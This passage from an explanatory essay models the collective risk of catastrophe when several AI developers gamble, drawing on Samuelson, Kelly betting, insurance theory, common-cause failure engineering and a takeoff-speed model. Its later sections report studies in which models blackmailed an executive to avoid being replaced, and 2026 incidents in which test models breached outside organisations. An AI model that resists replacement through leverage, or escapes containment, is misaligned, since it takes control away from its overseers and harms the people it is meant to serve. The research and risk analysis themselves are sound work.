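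Samuelson's proof works backwards from the last bet. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth he could reach along the way, from $10,000 poorer to $20,000 richer. If he had made 99 bets and could decline the last one, he would decline it whatever he had won or lost by then, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. For the same reason he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

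Perhaps the colleague was instead choosing whichever option was more likely to leave him better off. Samuelson considered this rule and found it worse. It would tell people to accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million, which few would want. It can also rank options in a circle. Suppose bet A offers a 51% chance of a small gain and a 49% chance of a large loss, while bet B offers a 51% chance of a small loss and a 49% chance of a large gain. By this rule, A beats doing nothing and doing nothing beats B, yet B beats A about 74% of the time. The rule also ignores how bad the less likely result would be, which is most of what matters with catastrophes.

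The weak point of Samuelson's proof, as he acknowledged in a footnote, is its premise that the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth. If single tosses become acceptable at higher incomes, and losses at lower incomes are not infinitely painful, a long series may be worth accepting. Ross (1999) centred his reply, *Adding Risks*, on this point and argued that accepting a series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual".

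Suppose, for example, that the colleague counts every dollar below his present wealth two and a half times as heavily as a dollar above it. One toss is then worth half of 200 minus half of 250, or −25, so he refuses. After two tosses he is $400 up with probability 1/4, $100 up with probability 1/2, and $200 down with probability 1/4. That is worth 100 + 50 − 125, or +25, so he accepts. Samuelson's premise fails here because a colleague who has won the first toss is $200 ahead and would accept another, since it can't put him below where he started.

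How often real people are in this position is still disputed. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, describes the general conditions behind Ross's result as a limit on how much utility a person can lose and no limit on how much they can gain. Economists more often assume that people mind a given risk less as they get richer, and Whelan finds that under this assumption a longer series is usually harder to accept. In one of his calculations, a person needs $401 in wealth to accept one of Samuelson's tosses but $1,103 to accept eleven. Utility in this calculation falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so nobody accepts a series that could cost them everything.

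Even if Ross is right about the colleague, AI developers can't use his argument for gambles where a single failure is fatal. The colleague can accept losing the first toss because he may win the second, but a developer's later success can't make up for a catastrophe that has already happened.

### Dividing a risk and adding risks

Samuelson thought that dividing risk among many owners makes insurers safe, and that the common explanation, that they insure many ships, leaves this out. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss. If it also doubles the number of its owners, the largest loss per owner stays the same and each owner's result becomes more certain. If it insures no new ships but each owner sells half of their shares to somebody new, every owner has less at risk than before.

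The colleague should therefore have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. He would have had the same small chance of losing money but could have lost at most $100, and the standard deviation of his winnings would have been $15. Cozzolino's *Introduction to Reprints of ‘Risk and Uncertainty’ and ‘Portfolio of Risky Projects’* presents dividing up risk in this way to actuaries as the real basis of insurance. Halving one's share of a risk cuts its variance to a quarter, whereas adding a second, independent risk of the same size doubles the variance.

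The forum analogy treated these two cases as the same. Ten teams that share a company's budget can each lose only a tenth of the money. But if ten AI developers each train a system capable of taking over the world, any one of those systems could cause the entire loss, so each developer after the first adds another full risk.

### Losses that cannot be shared out

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind applied the argument about sharing to governments in 1970. They concluded that a government that spreads a project's gains and losses over enough taxpayers can ignore the risk and judge the project by its expected value alone. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes their explanation that this works because many people share the risk of each investment, not because the government has many investments.

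Gallagher and Snow note in *Evaluating Uncertain Public Projects* that the decisive step in the argument is that sharing a risk among more people shrinks its total cost as well as the cost to each person. Otherwise, small costs to many people could still add up to a large one. Someone who faces a small risk would pay roughly ½ × a × variance to avoid it, where a measures their aversion to risk. If n people equally share a project with variance V, each share has a variance of V/n². Together they would pay n × ½ × a × V/n² = aV/(2n), which approaches zero as n grows.

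Suppose the result of a dam project has a standard deviation of $1 billion, and each taxpayer owns $100,000 and has a fairly ordinary aversion to risk (a = 0.00002 per dollar). If the result is split equally among a million taxpayers, each share has a standard deviation of $1,000, and each person would pay about $10 to avoid it, or $10 million in all. With a hundred million taxpayers, each share has a standard deviation of $10, and each person would pay a tenth of a cent. The total is then $100,000, which is trivial for a project of this size.

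Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), showed that this conclusion needs three conditions. The government must collect all the benefits, pay all the costs and pass on the net result through taxes. That result must be independent of people's other income. Each person's share of it must shrink towards zero as the population grows. They thought that few real projects meet these conditions. The returns on basic industries, for example, rise and fall with national income.

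They also pointed out that the theorem fails for public goods, which affect each person just as much when others enjoy them too. The proof requires one person's share multiplied by the population to approach a finite value as the population grows. A dam's profits meet this condition because doubling the population halves each person's share. But a lighthouse is just as useful to a captain however many other ships pass, so its benefit to one captain multiplied by the number of captains grows without limit.

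A catastrophe is the harmful equivalent of a public good, because someone who dies in it loses just as much if eight billion others die too. It also fails the other conditions, since it would destroy the incomes people were supposed to use to absorb the loss, and might leave no government to compensate anyone.

Investment in an AI company, by contrast, is easy to divide. A shareholder with a thousandth of a percent of the company can reasonably judge its projects by their expected profit. But that shareholder still bears the full risk of catastrophe, as does everyone who owns no shares. The usual financial methods can therefore make a dangerous project look almost riskless to its investors without reducing its main danger.

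### When one loss ends the game

A trader with $1,000 who risks $200 at a time on even odds will be ruined within five trades only by losing all five, which happens about 3% of the time. A trader who stakes the whole account on every trade has about a 97% chance of ruin within five. They might be equally good at choosing trades, but the one who makes smaller bets can be wrong several times and keep trading. Gamblers call the probability of losing everything the risk of ruin. In the weakest-link case, the developers resemble the trader who stakes everything each time, except that a loss would ruin everyone.

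In this situation, each success increases what the next gamble could destroy. Suppose the world's present prospects are worth 100, each successful gamble adds 10, and each gamble has a 5% chance of reducing everything to zero. The first gamble raises the expected value from 100 to 104.5 (0.95 × 110). After nine successes the prospects are worth 190, and a tenth gamble would leave the expected value at 190 (0.95 × 200). Someone who cares only about expected value would therefore stop after nine gambles, which carry a collective risk of 37%. If they kept going because the odds had always been good, they would eventually lose everything.

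Repeating a favourable gamble can ruin a player even when no single loss is total. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) criticises a well-known textbook for advising players to repeat a game many times if its expected value is favourable. This advice can fail when each result multiplies the player's money instead of adding to it. For example, a coin toss might raise your wealth by half on heads and cut it by 40% on tails. You gain 5% a toss on average, but one head and one tail together leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what you had. After a hundred tosses, $1,000 has grown to about $131,500 on average because a few very lucky players win huge sums, but the typical player, with fifty heads and fifty tails, has about $5.

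*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly 1956) works out how a gambler with useful information can maximize the long-run growth rate of their money. On an even-money bet that wins with probability w, the gambler should stake a fraction 2w − 1 of their money, or nothing if w is one half or less. With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler stakes 20% each time, and their money grows by about 2% a round in the long run. Staking everything each time would give a higher average, about 6.2 times the starting amount after ten rounds, but a 99.4% chance of being broke by then.

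Some people apply this to AI, arguing that Kelly's rule never allows a gambler to stake everything unless a win is certain, and that anyone who builds a technology that might destroy the world is staking everything. Critics have answered that AI research consists of many projects, so society can place small bets and increase them if they go well. This is sound advice for systems whose failures people can survive and learn from. But the size of a bet here is how much people would lose if it failed, so a cheap training run that could end in catastrophe still stakes everything.

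Kelly's rule is also not binding on everyone. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, objected that a strategy that will almost certainly leave its user ahead in the long run need not have the highest expected utility. Ross made a similar point. Maximising the growth rate means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so people who recommend it to everybody treat every other attitude to risk as irrational. Someone who valued each extra dollar equally would stake everything every time and accept near-certain ruin for a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. We therefore can't use the rule to prove that a developer should refuse a catastrophic gamble. But anybody who accepts one on grounds of expected value should know how much of that value comes from a few very lucky sequences of outcomes.

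### When losing is the default

The founder of FedEx staked everything, and it was probably the right decision. Suppose he needed to turn $5,000 into $24,000 and could make only even-money bets that he would win 49% of the time. If he always bet all his money, or just enough to reach the target when that was less, he would succeed nearly 20% of the time. If he bet $100 at a time until he reached the target or ran out of money, he would succeed about 0.04% of the time. Many small bets bring the result close to the average, which in an unfavourable game is a loss. For this reason, a company heading for bankruptcy should seek variance.

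The same reasoning applies to AI only if the outcome without the gamble is bad enough. Even if winning the bad bet guaranteed survival, taking it would improve humanity's prospects only if the chance of surviving without it were below 10%. For the forum participant who put that chance at 90%, taking the bet would lower the chance of survival by 80 percentage points.

Once people have made this comparison, the variance adds nothing. Someone with a 10% chance of survival should accept a gamble that raises it to 50%, and someone with a 90% chance should refuse a gamble that lowers it to 50%. The variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25 in both cases, so a person who sought variance would accept both gambles, and accepting the second would be a disastrous mistake.

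Even if humanity is default-dead, gambling now can be a mistake if waiting would improve the odds. FedEx had a fuel bill to pay at once, so its founder gave up little by gambling immediately. Humanity might be in serious danger over the next century and still have time to prepare a better gamble. Suppose other disasters have a 5% chance of destroying civilisation in the next ten years, and ten years of research would raise the gamble's chance of success from 10% to 30%. Waiting then gives a 28.5% chance of survival (0.95 × 0.3), almost three times the chance from gambling today.

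The default may also depend on what other developers do. Suppose four developers are each about to take an independent gamble with a 40% chance of failure, and a single failure is enough for catastrophe. Their collective risk is 87%. A fifth developer may conclude that the world is probably lost anyway, and that its own 40% gamble, which raises the risk to 92%, is worth taking for the chance of a prize. Each of the other four can reason the same way. All five would then be treating the danger as fixed, even though they could remove it by stopping together.

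The comparison with a failing company also makes an AI gamble look more defensible than it is. When a startup goes bankrupt, its staff find other jobs and its investors still have their other shares. A failed AI gamble could leave the world far worse off than the decline it was meant to avert, and most of the people affected would never have agreed to it. The FedEx story is famous because the founder won at blackjack with the company's last $5,000, and business books rarely mention companies that made the same bet and lost.

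### A checklist for averaging

Splitting one large gamble into many smaller ones lowers the risk of catastrophe when:

- The harms add up, and a failure by one developer leaves everyone else able to carry on.
- The expected total harm is well within what society can absorb. If it is well beyond that, splitting makes catastrophe more likely.
- The smaller gambles divide a fixed stake. If each new developer can do as much damage as the first, the gambles add risks instead of dividing one.
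- The correlation between the gambles is low enough that the floor ρσ² is tolerable.
- Many people can share each loss, so that nobody bears it in full.
- Developers can see how one gamble turned out before they take the next, and will stop if it went badly.

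## Estimate how far the developers' gambles are independent

Most of the calculations so far have treated the developers' gambles as independent. But developers train their systems in similar ways, read the same research and hire one another's staff, so if one loses control of an AI, we should be less confident that the others will keep control of theirs. Multiplying their separate probabilities therefore gives the wrong collective risk, sometimes by a very large factor.

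### Limits that hold under any dependence

Someone who knows nothing about the dependence can still put limits on the collective risk. In the weakest-link case, the chance of at least one failure can't be lower than the largest single p, because that developer's failure is already enough. Nor can it be higher than the sum of the p's, capped at 1. The sum counts every history in which somebody fails, and it counts a history twice if two developers fail in it. So

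max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

If five developers each fail with probability 20%, the probability that at least one fails is between 20% and 100%. It is 20% if they always fail together and 67% if their failures are independent. It reaches 100% if their failures never overlap, which could happen if each developer relied on a different one of five assumptions and exactly one of the assumptions was false.

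In the best-shot case, catastrophe requires every developer to fail, and the chance of that can't exceed the lowest p among them. For the same five developers, that chance is between 0 and 20%, and it is 0.03% if their failures are independent.

Wrongly assuming independence causes a much larger error in the best-shot case than in the weakest-link case, especially when each risk is small. Suppose the five developers each have a 1% risk of failure. The chance that at least one fails is between 1% and 5%, and assuming independence gives 4.9%, close to the maximum. The chance that all five fail is anywhere up to 1%, and assuming independence gives one in ten billion. If the developers actually fail together, assuming independence overstates the weakest-link risk about fivefold but understates the best-shot risk by a factor of a hundred million.

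### When alignment may be hard for everyone

The limits are often too wide to be useful, so it helps to say where the dependence comes from. One plausible source is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Suppose it is hard with probability 20%, in which case each developer fails with probability 80%. Otherwise it is easy, and each fails with probability 5%. A single developer's risk is still 20% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05). Once the difficulty is settled, the developers fail independently of one another, but they all face the same difficulty. The chance that at least one of the five fails is

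0.2 × (1 − 0.2⁵) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 38%,

and the chance that all five fail is

0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.05⁵ = 6.6%.

When the developers share the difficulty, the weakest-link risk is a little over half of what it would be if they were independent, but the best-shot risk is about two hundred times as high. The expected number of failures is one (5 × 0.2) in both cases, but the shared difficulty makes failures more likely to occur together. If any developer fails, the average number of failures is 1.5 when the developers are independent and 2.6 when they share the difficulty.

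In this example, one developer's result also greatly changes the estimate of the next developer's risk. If the first developer fails, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 20% to 80%, and the next developer's risk rises from 20% to 65%. If the first one succeeds, the next developer's risk falls to just under 9%. Developers can use this information only if they gamble one at a time, any failure is survivable, and the second system resembles the first closely enough for the lesson to carry over.

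Forecasters rarely say which kind of uncertainty they mean. Someone who puts the risk from advanced AI at 50% might think that each attempt has an independent 50% chance of failure, or that there is a 50% chance that current methods don't work at all. In the second case, adding developers hardly changes the weakest-link risk, and a hundred attempts offer little more protection than one. Asking forecasters how much their estimate would change if one developer succeeded would help distinguish these views.

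### How engineers model common causes

Reliability engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because a power plant with two emergency pumps is not much safer than a plant with one if the same flood disables both. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more items within a specified time, from a single shared cause, so that the system may no longer do its job. Engineers look for a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the others failed too. If an error in a maintenance manual makes a pump fail, the error is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that one crew follows the manual on every pump. An agreement among AI developers to share methods might strengthen the coupling without changing the root causes.

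The simplest common model adds one number, β (beta), the fraction of each item's failures that come from a cause shared by all the items. Suppose each of two pumps fails with probability 1%, and β is 10%. The probability that both fail is about 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)², or 0.11%, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. With a third pump, the probability that all of them fail drops only to 0.10%, because the shared cause disables the third pump too. Common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures, which is why engineers seldom gain much from more than two or three identical units. They do better by using different designs from different manufacturers and keeping the units physically apart.

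We can apply the same model to AI developers. If half of each developer's 20% risk came from a shared cause, that cause would occur 10% of the time, and the rest of the risk would be independent between developers.

| Five developers with a 20% risk each | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 0.03% |
| Half of each risk has a shared cause | 50% | 10% |
| Alignment is hard or easy for everyone | 38% | 6.6% |
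| Always fail together | 20% | 20% |

The correlation ρ between pairs of developers does not determine how likely the whole group is to fail. It is 0.44 when half of each developer's risk is shared and 0.56 in the hard-or-easy example, yet all five developers fail more often in the first case. When the shared cause occurs, every developer fails. In the hard-or-easy example, each developer still has a 20% chance of success when alignment is hard, so at least one of the five often succeeds.

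Nuclear engineers can estimate such quantities from records. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, explain the method used for commercial nuclear plants in the United States. For a group of m redundant components, the factor α_k (alpha) is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them failed from the same cause:

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m),

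where n_k is the number of events that disabled k components. For one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, α₂ is 1.07%, so roughly one failure event in ninety involves two pumps. But the figure depends heavily on the cause. It is 1.5% for design errors, 1.9% for human errors and 3.5% for environmental causes such as fire or debris. Across all types of equipment, faults inside a single component, such as wear, spread to other components about half as often as the average failure does.

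How far the gambles are independent seems to depend on what kind of mistake would make a developer fail. An employee carelessly giving a system access to the internet is a bit like a worn part in one machine, because other companies may have no such employee. A false belief about what training does to an AI's goals is more like a design error, and other developers probably share it.

Even the nuclear industry is running short of data. Its recorded common-cause events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, and the complete ones, which disabled every component in a group, fell from five a year to one every two years. Ma and colleagues warn that this will make estimation harder. They also describe a dispute about whether factors estimated within one reactor unit can be applied across neighbouring units, where the coupling is probably weaker. AI has the same difficulty,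 because two systems from one company may fail together far more often than two from rival companies. A company's record with its own models is therefore a poor guide to how often models across the industry would fail together.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Nobody has records of several developers losing control of their AIs, but researchers can count how often language models from different developers give the same wrong answers to test questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 13%, and 60% of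 the time on the second, where guessing would give 33%.

Pairs of models from the same company or built on the same architecture agreed somewhat more often. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes matched, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company, architecture and size. The researchers knew of no public connection between a model from Google and one from the company Writer, yet the two gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so an outsider who counted them as separate attempts would have been badly misled.

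These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake once both have made one, so they are not the ρ of the earlier formula and can't stand in for it. The collective risk depends on how often both models go wrong together. Two models could fail on the same questions no more often than chance and still choose the same tempting wrong answer whenever both failed.

A measure called error consistency comes closer to what is needed. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, meaning they have half of the possible agreement beyond 82%. For two equally accurate models, this number equals ρ. In this example, both models are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead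 of 1%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to account for which wrong answer a model chose and how confident it was. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to an unusual architecture might not reverse it. These results come from multiple-choice tests of models now at least a year and a half old. If the trend has continued, today's developers are less independent than the results suggest.

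Similar mistakes also make it harder for one company's model to check another's. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without showing them the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, and the effect persisted after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a small model from its own family and 67% for a more accurate model from another developer. A developer that asks a rival's AI to inspect its own may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

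The chance that every model fails on the same question is more directly relevant to the best-shot case. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) counted 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. Even if every model were wrong 80% of the time, independent models would all fail on only about three. Some questions are simply hard for everybody, which is the structure of the hard-or-easy example. (A question with a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern.)

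A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Voting therefore missed some right answers that at least one model had given. Likewise, in the best-shot case, a successful alignment method would protect everyone only if people could tell it apart from methods that merely seemed to work.

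Kim and colleagues also had language models rank job applicants for simulated firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.3% of applicants would be rejected everywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% were. Part of that overlap is reasonable, since some applicants are a poor fit for a job. Still, twenty separate decisions may give applicants little protection when the models rank applicants similarly.

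### Misbehaviour and safety methods across developers

Giving wrong answers on an exam is very different from acting against one's makers, so a closer test is to put models from many developers in the same situation and see whether they misbehave. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* did this with 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, a model with access to a fictional firm's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Models from every developer misbehaved in at least some of the study's tests.

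So the weakness was not peculiar to one company's training. But we can't estimate ρ from the study. Two models with those blackmail rates, 96% and 80%, would both blackmail in 77% of paired trials even if they were independent. Measuring dependence would require many different scenarios, including plenty in which some models behave well and others don't. The researchers also designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to protect itself, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

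Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, approached the question of independence through developers' safety methods. Developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, stacking several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. If the safeguards always fail together, however, they protect no better than a single safeguard would.

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The techniques included training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, and editing a model's internal representations. The conditions included a sudden jump in capability and developers being unwilling to accept a safer system that performs less well. Dung and Mai tentatively concluded, from argument rather than experiments, that many of the conditions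 threaten several techniques at once. The techniques still differed enough to make some combinations more promising than others.

They seem right to conclude that a mediocre technique that fails independently of the existing one can be worth more than a good technique that fails whenever the existing one does. Suppose a developer already has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. Adding another that fails 10% of the time, on the same occasions, leaves the risk at 10%. Adding an independent one that fails 30% of the time lowers it to 3%.

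### The incidents of 2026

During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each reached real organisations that the tests were not supposed to touch. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations. None was a catastrophe, but these incidents are the nearest thing so far to several developers losing some control over their systems in a single year.

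In each case, a developer was testing a capable model, and the barrier between the test and the outside world failed. The Meta and Google cases also shared a contractor, Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems. Developers who hire the same tester may inherit the same mistakes in how a test is set up, so a shared contractor is a natural coupling factor. If one faulty setup caused both failures, the two cases count as roughly one piece of evidence about how well developers contain their models. But the shared contractor doesn't establish that there was a shared faulty setup, and such a setup wouldn't explain the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, or why the models went as far as they did once a way out existed.

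Four developers failed in one year, but this doesn't show that they failed for a common reason. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of such an incident in a year, all four would have one in the same year only once in 10,000 years, so we can reject that hypothesis. But if each had a 90% chance, all four would have one in about two years out of three with no common cause. A high rate is quite believable because companies run a very large number of tests. The cases are therefore good evidence that such incidents are not both rare and independent, but weak evidence about which of those two assumptions is wrong.

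The way the cases came to light also makes it harder to estimate how dependent they are. A company that reads about a rival's incident is likely to search its own records, and may feel freer to publish what it finds. Disclosures would then cluster even if the incidents did not. Estimating the dependence would require the number of tests each developer ran, including those without incidents, and the results of developers who reported nothing. A shared register of incidents, kept the way nuclear regulators keep theirs, could provide this data within a few years.

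The incidents also led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work. This kind of dependence lowers the collective risk, because one developer's failure can make later failures at other developers less likely, but only if the first failure is small enough for everyone to survive.

### When developers share a safety method

Coordination would probably make the developers more alike. Suppose five developers each use their own safety method, and each method has an independent 10% chance of failing. The weakest-link risk, the chance that at least one fails, is 41%. If they all adopt one method of the same quality, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the risk falls to 10%. The risk falls because there is now one chance of catastrophe instead of five, even though no method has improved and no developer has become more careful.

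In the best-shot case, the same agreement makes catastrophe ten thousand times as likely, because five separate methods all fail once in 100,000 times, while the shared method fails once in ten.

The ability to absorb a failure or two changes the answer surprisingly fast:

| Catastrophe requires | Five separate methods | One shared method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 41% | 10% |
| 2 failures | 8.1% | 10% |
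| 3 failures | 0.86% | 10% |
| 5 failures | 0.001% | 10% |

In this example, separate methods are slightly safer than a shared one if society can survive one failure, and more than ten times as safe if it can survive two. People who want every developer to adopt a common safety standard are therefore assuming, often without saying so, that a single failure would be fatal. They may be right about very powerful systems. But for systems whose failures people can contain, a variety of methods is valuable, and a standard that removes it could do harm.

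Developers choosing a shared method would usually want the best one available rather than one picked at random. A shared method that fails 2% of the time looks better than five separate ones that each fail 10% of the time, unless a catastrophe requires at least three failures. But developers sharing a method would still make their own mistakes. If the method has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, and each of five developers separately has a 5% chance of applying it badly, the weakest-link risk is 30% (1 − 0.9 × 0.95⁵). Most of the benefit of agreeing on a method is lost unless the developers also learn to apply it reliably.

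When one developer's failure is enough for catastrophe, it is better for safeguards to fail independently within each company but for the companies to fail together. A company avoids failure if any one of its safeguards holds, and the chance that at least one company fails is lower when their failures coincide. Suppose every safeguard has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, and each developer uses two whose flaws are independent. Each developer then has a 1% risk of failure. The collective risk is 4.9% if all five developers use different pairs, but 1% if they all use the same pair. Under the weakest-link rule, then, developers should agree on a common set of safeguards that are as unlike one another as possible. But such a set may be hard to assemble if Dung and Mai are right that many techniques fail under the same conditions.

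### Banks that hold the same assets

Banking regulators face a similar choice. A bank that lends to only one industry fails if that industry collapses, so the usual advice is to lend to several. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, shows that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but makes many banks more likely to fail at once, because they end up with similar assets.

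A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose there are two industries and two banks, and each bank can absorb a loss of $6 million. In any year, the loans to an industry lose $10 million with probability 8% and $20 million with probability 2%, independently of the other industry. If each bank lends to a different industry, it fails whenever its loans lose money. Each bank fails in 10% of years, and both fail in 1% of years.

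Now suppose each bank holds half of the loans to each industry. A single $10 million loss costs each bank only $5 million, and both survive. But a $20 million loss in either industry, or a $10 million loss in both, costs each bank at least $10 million, and both fail. This happens 4.6% of the time. Each bank is less than half as likely to fail as before, but a joint failure is more than four times as likely.

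Whether the change is an improvement depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. An economy can usually cope when one bank fails, because other banks take over its customers, but it struggles when many fail together. Wagner finds that if a systemic crisis brings such extra costs, full diversification is no longer best, and the best amount may be very small. The regulator then has to choose between letting each bank make itself as safe as it can and requiring the banks to differ, which makes some of them less safe.

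An AI regulator would face this dilemma if every developer adopted the same full set of recommended safeguards. Each developer would be safer, but a flaw in the set would expose all of them at once. The bankers, though, want variety so that the surviving banks can carry on and help repair the damage. In the example, the chance that at least one bank fails falls from 19% to 4.6% when each bank diversifies. So if one bank's failure were enough to destroy the economy, the regulator would want them all to hold the same assets.

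## Judge whether going slower makes each gamble safer

The forum commenter who wanted everyone to go slower assumed that slower work is safer. We can test this assumption for one developer, or for several moving at the same speed, before asking what rivals would do.

### Danger from using a system and from improving it

Explosives pose a state risk for as long as they stay in a warehouse and a step risk each time someone moves them. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) traces this distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk".

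The economist Li Gan builds both dangers into a model of one stretch of AI development. It starts with AI that can automate the engineering work behind new AI systems and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. People in the field call this stretch the takeoff. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures capability on a scale F that runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Writing v for the speed at which F rises, the hazard in any month is

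λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S).

Here λ (lambda) is the hazard per month. The state hazard h(F) is the monthly danger of having a system of capability F in use. The step hazard k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the speed v gives a monthly figure. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the factor e^(−S) halves both dangers with each additional 0.69 of S.

Gan assumes that a developer who spends 5% of its computing power ("compute") on safety research adds 0.086 to S each month. That adds up to 1.03 over a year, and e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, so every later system is 36% as dangerous as it would otherwise have been.

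If a developer moves at half speed, the monthly step hazard halves but lasts twice as long, so the total stays the same. The total state hazard doubles, because the developer spends twice as long at each level of capability. In this model, moving at a constant slower pace can lower the risk only if people learn enough in the extra time to outweigh the extra exposure.

In this scenario, whose numbers are assumed rather than measured, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard H of 1.39. Gan assigns half of this hazard to state hazard and half to step hazard. He also assumes that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the upper half of the capability scale, which the developer crosses in the last three months.

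### Half the research does not take twice as long

At full speed, the developer puts half of its compute into capability research. Suppose it cuts that share to a quarter. Gan assumes that research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, so halving the share divides the speed by √2, or about 1.41. If its total compute stays fixed, the takeoff would last 25.5 months instead of 18.

But the developer's compute doubles every six months, so its capacity for research doubles every year, whatever share of the compute it uses for research. After T months, the research it has accumulated is proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1, which is 1.83 when T is 18. A developer working 1.41 times as slowly needs this quantity to reach 2.59, which takes 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months.

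| Share of compute for capability research | Months to the midpoint of the scale | Months from there to the end | Total months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 | 75% |
| 25% | 18.8 | 3.3 | 22.1 | 66% |
| 7.7% | 26.2 | 3.8 | 30.0 | 47% |

Even the cut to 7.7% adds less than a month to the dangerous upper half. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raises this as an objection to fixed limits on research compute. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that time is worth most near the end of the takeoff, when haste is riskiest and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety work.

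The early months still help in Gan's model because knowledge gained from weaker systems fully protects people against stronger ones. If much of that knowledge did not apply to stronger systems, a fixed limit on research would add most of its extra time early, when that time helps least.

### A year's pause, worked through

Suppose the developer instead stops improving its system for 12 months at the start of the takeoff, continues its usual safety research, and then follows the original schedule. For simplicity, suppose its compute doesn't grow during the pause. The first system is fairly safe, so using it for a year adds only about 0.02 to H. The hazard of the takeoff itself falls from 1.39 to 0.36 × 1.39, or 0.49. The total is 0.51, which gives a 40% probability of catastrophe.

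The 75% and 40% risk figures went into the model as assumptions, so they aren't evidence that a year's delay would reduce the risk by that much. AI Futures Project gave them as a worked example, with a 75% risk of takeover for a takeoff at full speed and about 40% if the government capped the risk each company may take, as judged by outside assessors. Gan treated that regime as equivalent to a year's pause and chose the rate of safety learning that would produce 40%, so the factor of 0.36 restates the forecasters' judgement.

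If the rate of learning is different, so is the benefit:

| Rate of safety learning, compared with Gan's assumption | Risk at full speed | Risk after a year's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 86% | 60% |
| Equal | 75% | 40% |
| One and a quarter times | 63% | 25% |
| Twice | 32% | 6% |

The same arithmetic gives a rule for short pauses. Pausing a little longer lowers the total risk if the state hazard of the present system is smaller than the monthly rate of learning multiplied by the cumulative hazard still ahead. At the start, the state hazard is about 0.002 a month and the benefit is 0.086 × 1.39, or 0.12, so a pause is easily worthwhile. At the midpoint of the capability scale, the comparison is 0.05 against 0.09. Close to the end it reverses, because the system in use is very dangerous and little of the takeoff remains to be made safer. (Gan counts no danger after the takeoff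 ends. If danger continues, late pauses are worth more than this rule implies.)

### When delay adds risk

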